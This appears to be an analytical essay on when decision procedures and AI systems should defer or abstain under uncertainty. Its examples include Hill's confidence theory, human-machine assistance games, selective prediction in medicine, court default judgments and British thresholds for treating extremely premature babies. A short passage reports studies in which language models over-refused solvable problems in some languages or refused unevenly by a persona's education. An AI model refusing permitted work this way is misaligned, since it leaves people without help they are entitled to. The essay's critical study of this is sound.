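The cost of deciding is the psychological cost of making a choice without the confidence it calls for, and it rises with the confidence required. Suppose this cost is 50 for an investor facing a major decision. The investor will pay an adviser who charges 30, but if the adviser charges 80, the investor will act on their best estimate instead. For a minor decision, the cost might be only 5, so the investor would not pay even 30.

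Hill also sketches a model that combines the two kinds of reason. For someone without enough confidence, deferring is worth the value of the other person's extra information, plus the cost of deciding that they avoid, minus the fee. An investor who would gain 20 from an adviser's knowledge and 15 from being spared the decision would therefore pay up to 35.

The model has some odd results when treated as advice. An investor who only just lacks the required confidence has the same cost of deciding as one who has no idea what to do, though Hill mentions a possible variant in which the cost depends on the shortfall in confidence. Someone with enough confidence decides even when deferring is free, also in the combined model. A confident doctor would therefore decline a free second opinion that might change the diagnosis.

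A doctor's discomfort also seems a poor reason for a hospital to make a patient wait. The hospital could instead weigh the harm of acting on a weak judgement, but then somebody has to say how large that harm is.

### What carries over to values?

The 2012 paper is about preferences, so the nested sets, the importance levels and the rule for deferring already apply to values. The paper also has a rule for when deferring is impossible, which is that the person should choose the option in which they are most confident. A doctor who had to treat the dangerous infection at once would therefore give tablets.

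Hill has not shown that the method of assigning a cost to deferral also works for uncertainty about values. Under the 2015 theorem, anyone whose choices meet ten conditions acts as if following the three steps, and we could in principle work out their cost of deciding from their behaviour. One condition is that the person never defers when the outcome of every option is certain. That is reasonable for someone who is unsure only of the facts, but it excludes a doctor who knows exactly what each treatment would do and still can't say which result is better. We could still propose the three steps for values, but the theorem would not support them.

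The fallback is also less secure, because it assumes that everyone has a best estimate. In the 2012 paper, Hill takes no position on whether a rational person must have a best guess about which option they prefer. Someone whose options are on a par, in Chang's sense, may have no best guess even when little is at stake.

The 2012 theory also concerns a person's own preferences. Hill doubts that, at the moment of choice, there is any separate fact about our preferences to be uncertain about, and considers it a category mistake to treat confidence in a preference as ordinary uncertainty. But when a doctor wonders which moral view is correct, there may be an answer that the doctor doesn't know, so applying the theory to moral uncertainty requires a further argument.

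### Who sets the importance and the caution?

The 2012 model takes the importance of each decision as given. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) lists several possible measures of the stakes, such as how bad the worst possible outcome is, but doesn't choose between them. The 2015 model infers the stakes from a person's choices about when to defer and at what price. Those choices may show how important one person considers a decision, but they can't settle a disagreement between two people about its importance.

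People who disagree about values will often disagree about the stakes too. A decision about cages for millions of hens matters a great deal if hens' lives have some moral value, but little if they have none. A procedure that uses the stakes to decide which views to count is therefore circular, because the stakes depend on those views.

One solution is to use the highest importance that any admissible view assigns. Hill suggests something similar for a choice among options that differ in importance. But with this rule, a single person who thought every case was extremely important could make the procedure defer far more often.

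The cautiousness coefficient is also open to dispute. Hill illustrates this with Ann and Bob, who are each considering a $1 billion bet that a ball drawn from an urn will be black. They hold the same beliefs with equal confidence. Bob is willing to rely on the judgement that the chance of black is between 25 and 75 per cent. Ann requires more confidence for such a large bet, so she allows for any chance from 0 to 100 per cent. Neither has made a mistake, and Hill treats the difference as a matter of taste or values.

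For public decisions, Hill wants experts to say how confident they are in the facts and policymakers to set the level of caution. For example, *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) cites an assessment of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The assessment rates warming of 2.5 to 4°C as likely, with high confidence, and warming below 5°C as very likely, but with only medium confidence. Policymakers could then decide whether medium confidence is enough for a particular plan.

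This division of labour is much harder when the dispute is about values. Scientists can report how confident they are in a temperature range, but it takes a value judgement to decide how plausible a weighting is, and another to decide how cautious to be. A committee that wants to avoid a decision can call a rival weighting plausible or call for more caution, and either will lead it to defer. So setting the cautiousness coefficient takes as much judgement as setting the penalty for abstaining in Chow's rule.

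### Urgent decisions

The most important decisions often can't wait. Under the 2012 rule, the doctor gives tablets for a mild infection but defers when the patient is likely to die. Hill says people should not act on preferences they lack confidence in "if they can possibly avoid it". The doctor can avoid acting, but the delay may kill the patient.

The 2015 rule does better if the loss from deferring includes the harm of delay. If the loss from deciding is 50 and the loss from an hour's delay is 10, the doctor should call the ethics committee. If the loss from the delay is 500, the doctor should act on the best estimate. Higher stakes tend to raise both losses, so they favour deferring only when the loss from deciding rises faster.

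In a dispute about values, however, how bad it is to delay may depend on the disputed question. Leaving the infection untreated for another day does no wrong if the patient's refusal should stand, but it may shorten the patient's life by years if the refusal should not. The doctor can't judge whether deferring is worse than deciding without already taking a view on the refusal.

Hill describes two strategies for forced choices under factual uncertainty. People who "respect confidence", such as a doctor choosing a treatment, use only the beliefs that are firm enough for the stakes and combine them with a cautious rule, such as picking the option with the best worst case. People who "go on hunches", such as a general in the heat of battle, use all their beliefs. Both decisions can be matters of life and death, so the stakes alone don't determine which strategy is appropriate. When the weightings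 are disputed, a cautious rule's answer can depend on the unit of loss, as the kidney example showed.

### Are such choices consistent?

Someone might gladly add a $10 bet on an uncertain event to any portfolio, but hesitate to buy 1,000 such bets at once because staking $10,000 calls for more confidence. Under the standard theory, if each added bet is an improvement, adding all 1,000 must be one too. Hill replies that this person never prefers the reverse and only lacks a preference where the standard theory requires one, so such cases are "abstentions" from the standard principle rather than violations of it.

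That is correct, but the person can still end up with $10,000 in bets by buying them one at a time. Similarly, a hospital could settle a thousand minor cases on a weak value judgement and end up with a policy that it would have deferred if someone had proposed it outright. To prevent this, a procedure should base importance on the whole run of similar cases.

When people can't defer, their choices can even go round in a circle. Hill gives an example with three options, whose payoffs depend on whether some event happens:

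| Option | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| F | 500 | 500 |
| G | 4,100 | −2,000 |
| H | 1,000 | 0 |

The best estimate of the event's probability is 0.6, but if either option in a comparison could lose 2,000, the stakes require a range from 0.4 to 0.8. The chooser scores each option by its lowest expected value:

- F against G: G could lose 2,000, so the wide range applies. F scores 500 and G scores 440, so F wins.
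- G against H: the wide range applies again. G scores 440 and H scores 400, so G wins.
- H against F: neither can lose money, so the best estimate is enough. H scores 600 and F scores 500, so H wins.

Hill fixes this by attaching the stakes to each option instead of each pair. H then always scores 600, F 500 and G 440, so there is no circle. Falling back on a single best-estimate ranking also avoids the problem, since one ranking can't contain a circle.

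Critics have also argued that people who reason with sets of probabilities can't keep to their plans. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, discusses an investor in a company that is testing a drug. The chance of a regular result is one third, but nobody knows how the other two thirds divide between good and bad. The investor prefers bets with known odds, so she would rather win $10 million if the result is regular than if it is good, and would rather win it if the result is good or bad than if it is regular or bad. If she then learns that the result is not bad, both choices become a choice between winning on regular and winning on good, so whatever she now prefers conflicts with one of her earlier preferences.

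Hill replies that consistency concerns only the situations a person has planned for. If the investor thought she might learn something else, or nothing at all, her earlier preferences need not match her preferences after this particular report. If she did expect to learn exactly whether the result was bad, then consistency rules out beliefs that would produce the original pair of preferences. This limit on her beliefs would matter in a hospital, where a protocol often lists the possible test results in advance. The argument is about cautious choices under factual uncertainty, so it doesn't show that deferring over values is consistent over time.

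In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga raises a different objection. One bet wins $15 if a statement is true and loses $10 if it is false. A second bet wins $15 if the statement is false and loses $10 if it is true. Together they pay $5 whatever happens. Many theories that use sets of probabilities, including a forerunner of Hill's, allow someone to reject both bets and miss a certain $5. Elga considers this plainly irrational for anyone who wants money.

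Hill shows that people who follow the confidence approach will never accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but this result doesn't address gains they might miss. A broader reply is that the standard theory's difficulty in handling severe uncertainty outweighs any advantage it has in sequences of choices.

The same problem can arise with values. Suppose one health programme would give one group of patients 15 units of benefit and leave another group 10 units worse off, and a second programme would do the reverse. A committee that can't agree on how to weigh the groups may defer on each programme, although adopting both would leave each group 5 units better off. Under the 2012 rule, the committee would still defer if it considered the programmes together, because someone who cares mainly about the first group will prefer the first programme alone, so no option is best on every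 ranking. But no weighting that counts both groups ranks "neither programme" first. If deferring means that neither goes ahead, the amendment suggested earlier for the unanimity rule would forbid deferring.

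## Is abstaining neutral, and who should decide instead?

If a committee defers on both health programmes, neither group benefits until the committee returns to the question. The main objection to abstaining from disputes about values is that the default outcome still affects people, and it usually suits one side better than the other.

American debt cases show how much a default can decide. A company that has bought unpaid debts can sue a debtor and, if the debtor doesn't respond, ask for a "default judgment", an uncontested ruling in its favour. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that defendants respond in only 6 per cent of debt collection cases in the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. Lawmakers could have required a full hearing whenever a debtor doesn't respond, but the rule they chose puts the burden of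 acting on debtors, many of whom can't afford a lawyer.

### When does waiting decide the case?

Suppose a patient arrives in hospital struggling to breathe, perhaps because of pneumonia. If the doctors can't agree on whether to give antibiotics and postpone the decision until tomorrow, the patient goes without them tonight, which is what an opponent of treatment would have chosen. By tomorrow the drugs may no longer help, so the delay can have the same effect as refusing treatment.

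Delay can also keep options open. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of internal bleeding. Blood thinners would stop the clot from growing but might cause a serious bleed, and clinical guidelines don't settle which risk to take. The doctor prefers to monitor the patient closely without drugs. If the patient stays stable, the doctor can still start the drugs tomorrow, but can't undo a major bleed. Waiting still favours people who fear the bleed more than the clot, and the clot could turn out to be fatal. But people who fear the clot more lose much less by waiting than in the pneumonia case, because their preferred treatment remains available.

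Before abstaining, a procedure can check for this difference by estimating how much of each option's value would remain after the delay. If one option would disappear, abstaining is a choice against it. Sometimes a different default solves the problem. The hospital could start antibiotics at once and stop them if the doctors later decide against treatment. Whoever sets the default therefore makes part of the decision and should have to justify it.

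Abstaining isn't neutral, even if causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Many people accept some version of that distinction. They might think, for example, that giving a drug that kills a patient is worse than letting a patient die while doctors deliberate. But doctors have a duty to care for their patients, so they have to answer for withholding antibiotics in a way that a passer-by would not. Setting a threshold is also an act, since the designer chooses in advance which patients will wait. And not everyone accepts the distinction. Someone who cares only about outcomes gives a death the same weight whether a drug or a delay caused it, so a designer who uses the distinction to defend abstaining by default is taking a side in a moral disagreement.

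### Who has a claim to decide?

The person who will live with the result usually has the strongest claim to decide. If the patient with the clot understands the risks, their consent can justify either monitoring or treatment, even when doctors disagree about which is better. An unconscious patient can't consent, so someone else, such as a parent, may have to decide. Consent also isn't enough when people's interests conflict. If a kidney goes to someone further down the list, the patient at the front loses it, and neither can consent for the other.

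A professional's claim to decide rests on expertise. Doctors know more than most patients about how often blood thinners cause bleeding, and can act within minutes. But knowing more about the consequences doesn't give anyone more authority over how to weigh them. In Pozzi and colleagues' example, a hypothetical AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners because that produced the best outcomes in similar patients. This patient, however, has had bad experiences with such drugs and worries about bleeding. Calling those outcomes "best" assumes some view of how bad a bleed is compared with a clot, and the patient may not share it.

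Pozzi and colleagues criticise three general rules for disagreements between a doctor and a system: deferring to the system, overruling it, and having a second doctor break the tie. They argue that superior knowledge need not settle the matter, and that the doctor and the system may both be partly right. A second doctor might notice a misread scan, but has no more authority than the first to decide how much this patient should fear a bleed. Expertise still matters to that decision, because a doctor who has seen many people recover from a bleed can describe what it is like, which may change the patient's view. This is a reason for the doctor to advise the patient before the patient decides.

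A committee can bring together people with different values and make them explain their views to one another. It has a good claim to decide when no one person's consent is enough, as when two patients need the same bed. But whoever picks the members influences the result, and shared responsibility can mean that nobody is accountable for the decision. Committees also take time, and one that can't agree may defer again, which leaves the default in place for longer.

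An elected body represents many people who will never sit on a committee, and voters can replace it. This entitles it to set general weightings, such as how much a patient's place in the queue for a kidney should count. But it is too slow to decide individual cases, a majority may choose rules that burden a minority, and children cannot vote. The debt cases show how to divide the work. Californian law lists what a debt buyer must prove, and court staff check each case against the list.

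A lottery can be fair because it gives everyone the same chance, which suits two patients with equally strong claims to one kidney. It is unfair when one claim is stronger, so someone must first judge that the claims are equal. It is also a poor way to decide whether to treat a single patient who can speak for themselves, because giving each option an equal chance doesn't make the decision fairer to anyone.

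When a decision mainly affects one competent adult, that adult should normally make it. When one person's gain is another's loss, a committee that applies weightings set by an elected body has a better claim to decide than a professional acting alone, if the committee can meet in time.

### Should a machine defer to someone who makes mistakes?

A person with the right to decide may still choose badly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies this problem with an "assistance game", in which a machine tries to give a person what they want but has to learn their preferences from their earlier choices. The machine can carry out a new proposal, do nothing, or defer, letting the person choose between the proposal and the status quo. Doing nothing keeps the status quo, so its value is whatever the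 status quo is worth to that person.

Their results depend on whether the person is fully rational and whether the machine is certain of the person's preferences:

| | Machine is certain | Machine is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational person | deferring ties with the best alternative | deferring is optimal |
| Fallible person | deferring is never optimal | it depends on the case |

A machine can do no better than defer to a fully rational person, but deferring to a fallible person helps only if the machine can learn something from the answer.

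In the uncertain case, whether the machine should act or defer to a person depends on how often that person errs. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the machine estimates a 60 per cent chance that its proposal is 10 points better than the status quo and a 40 per cent chance that it is 10 points worse. Acting has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Someone who never erred would accept the proposal only if it was better, so deferring to them would be worth 6. If the person chooses wrongly 20 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 4, and at 50 per cent it is worth 1. Acting and deferring are worth the same when the person errs 40 per cent of the time, which is also the machine's chance of being wrong.

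*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) reports the same pattern in a simulation with environmental data. The program's own answers were right in about 93 per cent of the cases it passed to reviewers. Simulated reviewers with 90 per cent accuracy lowered overall accuracy from 92.7 to 91.3 per cent, while those with 95 per cent accuracy raised it to 93.6 per cent. Designers therefore need to measure how accurate the reviewers are.

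Asking can also have a downside. Benavoli and colleagues show that when it does, a machine that is certain of the person's preferences never defers, even to a fully rational person. An uncertain machine should defer only if the expected gain makes up for the downside. Their model has one person, whose preferences determine what counts as a mistake, so we can't use it to decide whom to ask when two people disagree.

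The model also explains why people can look inconsistent when they have to choose between incomparable options. Suppose someone scores one job 8 for interest and 2 for closeness to family, and another job 3 and 7. She has no fixed view of how the two goals compare, but she has to choose. On Monday she happens to give interest a weight of 0.55 and closeness 0.45, so the first job wins by 5.3 to 4.8. On Tuesday she swaps the weights, and the second job wins by 5.2 to 4.7. An observer who assumes she has a single ranking will conclude that she makes mistakes, even though she would always choose a job that was better on both counts.

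A machine that is certain of its estimate has no reason to defer to someone who seems error-prone. Benavoli and colleagues note that developers usually train language models on choices in which people must pick one of two answers and can't call them incomparable. If people can call the answers incomparable, deferring to a rational person is again never dominated. But the formal model also assumes that the person keeps the status quo unless the proposal is better, so the default outcome still settles the incomparable cases, as in Bewley's theory.

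### Who has to wait?

Deferrals are rarely spread evenly across cases. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, of which 3.2 per cent showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10 per cent of all the X-rays, they deferred between 38 and 48 per cent of those with a collapsed lung. *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (2026) finds that malignant cases are over-represented among deferred scans. This directs specialists' attention to the patients who need it most if the scans are reviewed promptly, but when the queue is long, people with cancer are more likely than others to be left waiting.

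The burden can also fall on demographic groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) considers a lender whose software withholds its uncertain predictions from loan officers. Predictions tend to be less certain for groups with little data in the lender's records, so their members more often face a slower manual review whose outcome depends on the officer. In the United Kingdom, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful indirect discrimination unless it is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that an uncertainty threshold could fail this test, partly because less restrictive methods exist, such as showing the prediction with a warning. They accept that a warning may not improve decisions, and cite evidence that most human overrides are no better than random or favour people who already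 have an advantage.

Capping every group's error rate doesn't remove the problem. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out that a group whose cases produce more errors will then get fewer answers. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) proposes a program that also abstains when a confident prediction looks discriminatory, and explains its reasons to the reviewer. When a prediction looks both discriminatory and uncertain, the program reverses it instead of abstaining, so the designer's test of fairness decides the outcome in those cases.

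The evidence on language models is mixed. In *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), when the prompt alerted them to unsolvable mathematics problems, several multilingual models declined more solvable ones in French and Greek than in English. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) asked a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to answer questions about abortion stigma as various fictional people. The model refused for 61 per cent of those without a high school education and 4 per cent of those with some college. Some refusals cited the fictional person's age, which may explain part of the gap. But outright refusals of medical questions are now rare. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models in nine languages, and the highest refusal rate was 2 per cent, for GPT-4o in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 per cent of questions overall.

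### How do people respond when a program abstains?

Designers often assume that a doctor who receives no prediction will decide as if the program did not exist. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 American clinicians. Each read descriptions of nine real patients with acute respiratory failure, three alone and six with a program, and chose treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which can occur together. The program showed about half the clinicians every prediction. For the rest, it withheld some predictions, most of them wrong, and displayed a message that it "defers to you".

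On the predictions that the program showed to one group and withheld from the other, the results were:

| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Needless treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Program shows the predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Program withholds them | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the rise in needless treatment, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than when they worked alone, even though they had ticked a box to confirm that an abstention was not an opinion about the patient. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read an abstention as a sign that the disease was absent, or focused on the diseases for which they did see a prediction. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, though the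 study was too small to test that difference. Abstention therefore pushed clinicians towards not treating, which is also what happens if nobody orders a drug. In respiratory failure, missing a needed treatment may be more harmful than giving a needless one.

People who want a particular decision may respond too. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) models applicants who can fake a better score but not become better qualified. Suppose true scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, anyone above 0 is qualified, and each applicant is willing to fake up to 1 point. If the program accepts every score of 0 or more, everyone between −1 and 0 fakes a pass, so a quarter of all applicants are wrongly accepted. If it abstains on scores between −1 and 1, no unqualified applicant can reach the new pass mark of 1, but every qualified applicant between 0 and 1 has to fake a higher score to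 get a decision.

When faking is easier, abstention can increase the total amount of it. If applicants will fake up to 3 points and the program abstains on scores between −2 and 2, only half of the unqualified applicants fake a score instead of all of them. But each one who fakes adds more points, and the total faked by unqualified applicants rises by a quarter. This is a theoretical result, and real applicants may not know the threshold or calculate so carefully.

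### Do reviewers decide well under load?

Handing a case to a person helps only if the person has time to review it. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend about four minutes on each request for a default judgment, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the request and found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10 per cent should have led to a smaller award, and 32 per cent needed corrections first. Their research assistants took about 14 minutes per case. For up to 30,000 requests a year, spending 14 minutes on each would take up to 7,000 hours, compared with 2,000 hours at four minutes each.

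The audit doesn't prove that haste caused the errors, but evidence from patent offices also suggests that haste leads to worse decisions. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research finding that when promotions left examiners with less time per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. In both settings, overloaded reviewers tend to approve what they are given, so a nominal review can become another default. Better tools may help. In an experiment by Worledge and colleagues with 66 law students, an AI assistant that cited passages from the file made reviewers 6 per cent more accurate and 26 per cent faster.

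The mix of deferred cases matters as well as the number. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. When most of the images were of one type, people made more mistakes on that type than when the split was even. The researchers suspect that participants expected a more balanced set and began to doubt their correct answers. Sorting galaxies is an easy task for amateurs, so radiologists may behave differently, but the queues in the X-ray study were also lopsided, so it is worth testing whether radiologists make the same mistake.

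All this makes it harder to assign abstention a fixed cost. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) notes that when experts have limited time, the cost of a deferral depends on the state of the queue. As the queue lengthens and that cost rises, Chow's rule lowers the confidence threshold, so the program decides more cases itself. The unanimity rule doesn't account for this cost, so it would keep sending disputed cases to reviewers whether or not they had time to read them. Once the reviewers fall behind, the cases they haven't reached get the default outcome. They should therefore start with cases in which waiting amounts to refusal, such as the patient who may have pneumonia, and leave until later those in which every option will still be available.

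## How do doctors and parents divide decisions about extremely premature babies?

A baby born after 23 weeks of pregnancy, instead of the usual 40, will die without intensive care, and doctors have to begin it within minutes of the birth. They rarely have time to convene a committee, so in many countries they follow two thresholds that their profession has set in advance. Below the lower threshold they don't offer intensive care, and above the upper one they expect to give it. In the grey zone between the two, they consider either choice permissible and defer to the parents.

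Intensive care at this age usually means a breathing tube, a ventilator and months in hospital, with many painful procedures. The alternative is comfort care, in which staff relieve any pain and the parents can hold their baby, who usually dies within minutes or hours. The figures in the first two columns below come from *Perinatal Management of Extreme Preterm Birth Before 27 Weeks of Gestation* (2026) by the British Association of Perinatal Medicine (BAPM), the professional body behind the national guidance. The last column combines them.

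| Completed weeks | Survive, if treated | Survivors with severe impairment | Die or have severe impairment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 21% | 1 in 3 | 86% |
| 23 | 42% | 1 in 4 | 68% |
| 24 | 69% | 1 in 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 78% | 1 in 9 | 30% |
| 26 | 85% | 1 in 12 | 22% |

At 24 weeks, for example, 69 per cent of treated babies survive and four-fifths of the survivors have no severe impairment. So about 55 per cent of treated babies survive without severe impairment, and the other 45 per cent die or have a severe impairment. BAPM counts an impairment as severe if the child has an IQ below 55, cerebral palsy that requires at least a walking aid, blindness or profound hearing loss. The survival figures cover births in England and Wales in 2020 and 2021. The impairment figures are rougher, especially at 22 weeks, because researchers have followed up very few children born that early.

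### Where do doctors put the limits?

*Viability and thresholds for treatment of extremely preterm infants* (Di Stefano, Wood and colleagues, 2021) reports a summer 2020 survey of 336 British doctors and specialist nurses about a baby born in fair condition with the usual risks for its age. The respondents gave the earliest day of pregnancy at which they would provide intensive care if the parents asked for it, and the latest day at which they would withhold it if the parents asked them to. The median answers put the grey zone, in which doctors and nurses would follow the parents' wishes, between 22 weeks 1 day and 24 weeks 0 days.

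Surveys in 2008 and 2016 had found a lower threshold of 23 weeks. The upper threshold had not moved since 2016, so the period in which parents decide had grown from about one week to nearly two. In 2019, BAPM advised that doctors could consider intensive care from 22 weeks, but practice was already changing. In 2016, 23 per cent of babies born alive before 23 weeks received intensive care.

Doctors became willing to treat younger babies at the parents' request, but no more inclined to insist on treating older ones. Similarly, 84 per cent agreed that advances in care had changed how they felt about resuscitating babies at 23 weeks, but only 58 per cent said the same about not resuscitating them. If prognosis alone set the limits, better survival should have lowered both, so the upper limit may depend partly on how much say doctors think parents should have.

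The respondents could pick any day, but 81 per cent of the lower thresholds fell on the first day of a week, and 87 per cent of the upper ones fell on the first or last day. A baby's prognosis doesn't change abruptly between 23 weeks 6 days and 24 weeks. The recorded age is also uncertain, since an early scan is accurate to within five days in 95 per cent of pregnancies. A baby whose true age is 22 weeks 3 days may have a recorded age of 21 weeks 6 days. Whole weeks are easy to remember and to pass on at a change of shift, and many respondents may have repeated the limits in the guidelines. These are reasons to use a round number, but they don't show which week it should be.

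### Why do countries draw the line in different places?

*A structured comparison and reflection on international position statements and professional guidance* (Peterson, Southwood and colleagues, 2025) compared guidelines from the ten countries that spend the largest share of their national income on health. For babies born at 22 weeks, eight countries advised comfort care, the United States advised individual assessment, and Japan advised intensive care. At 23 weeks, three still advised comfort care and six advised individual assessment. At 24 weeks, none advised comfort care as the standard approach.

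Counting the eight together hides differences in how they treat births at 22 weeks. German guidance lets parents choose intensive care at 22 weeks if the baby weighs more than 400 grams, and the British guidance of 2019 allowed it when other risk factors were favourable. New Zealand's guideline did not cover 22 weeks, so Peterson and colleagues assumed that doctors there would give comfort care.

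Survival rates seem to explain much of the spread. The Japanese guideline gives survival at 22 weeks as 60 to 80 per cent, while the Austrian, Swiss and Belgian ones give it as zero. But if doctors give every baby only comfort care, none will survive, even if intensive care could have saved some. When a guideline uses zero survival as a reason not to treat, that figure may be a result of its own advice.

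The 2019 change in British guidance shows how large this effect can be. Smith, van Blankenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of national guidance on survival for babies born at 22 weeks'*, compared births at 22 weeks in England and Wales in the two years before and after the change. In 2018 and 2019, 524 babies were alive when labour began. Doctors gave 59 of them active treatment, and 13 survived to leave neonatal care. In 2020 and 2021, there were 477 such babies, doctors treated 183, and 39 survived. Survival rose from 2.5 to 8.2 per cent of babies alive at the start of labour because doctors treated more of them. Among treated babies, survival barely changed, from 22 to 21 per cent, even though the later group included a larger share of babies under 500 grams, so treatment may also have improved somewhat.

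Those 39 survivors are 8 per cent of the babies alive at the start of labour, 12 per cent of those born alive, 21 per cent of those treated and 29 per cent of those admitted to a neonatal unit. Parents who are deciding whether to ask for treatment need the figure for treated babies, 21 per cent. During the consultation on BAPM's *Perinatal Management of Extreme Preterm Birth Before 27 Weeks of Gestation* (2019), one neonatologist argued that every baby at 22 weeks was at extremely high risk, because only about 5 per cent of those alive at the start of labour then survived. BAPM replied that this figure was potentially misleading because it includes babies who die because of a decision not to treat them.

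Policy on whom to treat does not explain the whole gap. Of babies admitted to neonatal units at 22 weeks, 46 per cent in Sweden were alive at one year, while 29 per cent in England and Wales survived to leave neonatal care. Experience may account for some of the difference, because survival is higher in hospitals that treat more of these babies. If so, a country may gradually get better at treating them once it starts, and it won't learn how many it could save unless it does.

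Values must also play a part, because guidelines that cite higher survival do not consistently favour treatment more. The Swiss guideline cites 31 per cent survival at 24 weeks and recommends intensive care. The Canadian one cites 67 per cent, with a disability rate that is no higher, and recommends an individual assessment. The figures come from different years and count different groups of babies, but it is hard to see how survival alone could explain why the guideline with the lower figure favours treatment more. The Canadian doctors may be just as hopeful about treatment but more willing to let parents refuse it.

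Peterson and colleagues conclude that culture probably matters more than money, since all ten countries spend heavily on health. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they did not measure spending on newborn care, and a comparison of high-spending countries cannot show what happens when money is short. Resources certainly matter within a country. For example, BAPM regards most babies born before 23 weeks in a hospital without a neonatal intensive care unit as having too poor a chance to justify treatment, and advises against transferring them after birth.

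### From weeks to bands of risk

Gestational age is a convenient measure, but other things also affect a baby's chances. In *Decision-making at the borderline of viability* (Gillam, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2017), the neonatologist and ethicist Dominic Wilkinson gives the example of Mary and Mark. A rule based on gestational age would treat them alike, because both are due to be born at just over 24 weeks. Both mothers have had steroids to prepare the baby for birth. Mary weighs 750 grams and has an estimated 33 per cent risk of death or profound impairment. Mark's estimated risk is 71 per cent, because he weighs only 550 grams and boys do worse than girls at this age.

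Wilkinson therefore proposed setting the limits by prognosis, and later served on the working groups for both the 2019 and 2026 British guidance. The 2019 version introduced three bands of risk, and the 2026 revision keeps the same figures:

| Risk of death or severe impairment, if treated | BAPM's name for the band | What doctors should do |
|---|---|---|
| over 90% | extremely high | give comfort care and not offer intensive care |
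| 50% to 90% | high | decide jointly with the parents, guided by their wishes |
| under 50% | moderate | give intensive care, at least at first |

The revision keeps one limit based on age, which is that doctors should never offer intensive care before 22 weeks. It also states more firmly that babies in the top band should receive comfort care.

Wilkinson arrived at 50 and 90 per cent by asking what prognosis matched the weeks in which doctors already agreed that parents should decide. The bands therefore rest on the same value judgements as the old limits. The kidney panel described earlier could choose its weightings in the same way, by working back from cases on which everyone agreed. Doctors can apply Wilkinson's bands to cases the old rule handled badly, such as Mark's, and the limits move when treatment improves. Doctors using weeks had been slow to adjust. A study in Chicago found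 that mortality among babies born before 26 weeks fell from 80 to 28 per cent between 1988 and 2008, but the boundaries of the grey zone did not change.

We can work out what weighting of harms the bands imply. Suppose the mistake of giving comfort care to a baby who would have done well is M times as bad as the mistake of giving intensive care that ends in death or severe impairment. Treating is then better when the chance of a good outcome exceeds 1/(1 + M). This threshold is 50 per cent if the two mistakes are equally bad and 10 per cent if M is 9, so the British grey zone, which runs from 10 to 50 per cent, corresponds to values of M between 1 and 9. BAPM does not derive the zone this way, but the calculation shows that the rule leaves out parents whose M falls outside that range. Parents who want treatment for a baby with a 5 per cent chance put M at 19 or more, and parents who refuse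 it for a baby with a 60 per cent chance put M below about 0.7.

The calculation also depends on adding death and severe impairment together, as the bands do. This counts a blind child's survival as the same kind of outcome as a death, which many parents and many blind people would reject. An average baby at 22 weeks has a 21 per cent chance of surviving, but a 14 per cent chance of surviving without severe impairment. Doctors who tell parents which band their baby is in have already chosen between these figures, and that choice is a value judgement. BAPM defends its focus on the most severe disabilities by arguing that only these could affect whether survival is in the baby's interests, but it accepts that families differ about which outcomes are acceptable. Stanak (2018), in *Professional ethics*, gives a reason to be cautious about any fixed list. A few decades ago, doctors let some babies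 with Down's syndrome die because they considered the outcome unacceptable, and few would do so now.

What the parents want can also affect a baby's risk band. In one of BAPM's worked cases, a woman goes into labour at 22 weeks 3 days in a hospital without a neonatal intensive care unit. If the baby is born immediately, the risk is extremely high and doctors should give comfort care. But if the parents want treatment, staff can try to delay the birth, give steroids and move the woman to a better-equipped hospital. Two days later, the risk has fallen to high, and the parents may choose intensive care. If the parents had not wanted treatment, the baby would have stayed in the extremely high risk band.

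Prognosis is also much harder to measure than age. In the same 2020 survey, Wood, Di Stefano and colleagues described five pregnancies and asked for the baby's chance of survival with treatment (*Individualised decision making*, 2021). Estimates ranged from 5 to 90 per cent. For a boy of normal weight at 22 weeks 6 days, the middle half of the answers ran from 20 to 50 per cent. Respondents mostly agreed on the risk band, but the figures they gave often lay outside the band they had chosen. Parents in the grey zone may therefore hear very different odds from different doctors. A validated risk calculator would help, but Wood and colleagues knew of none designed for Britain.

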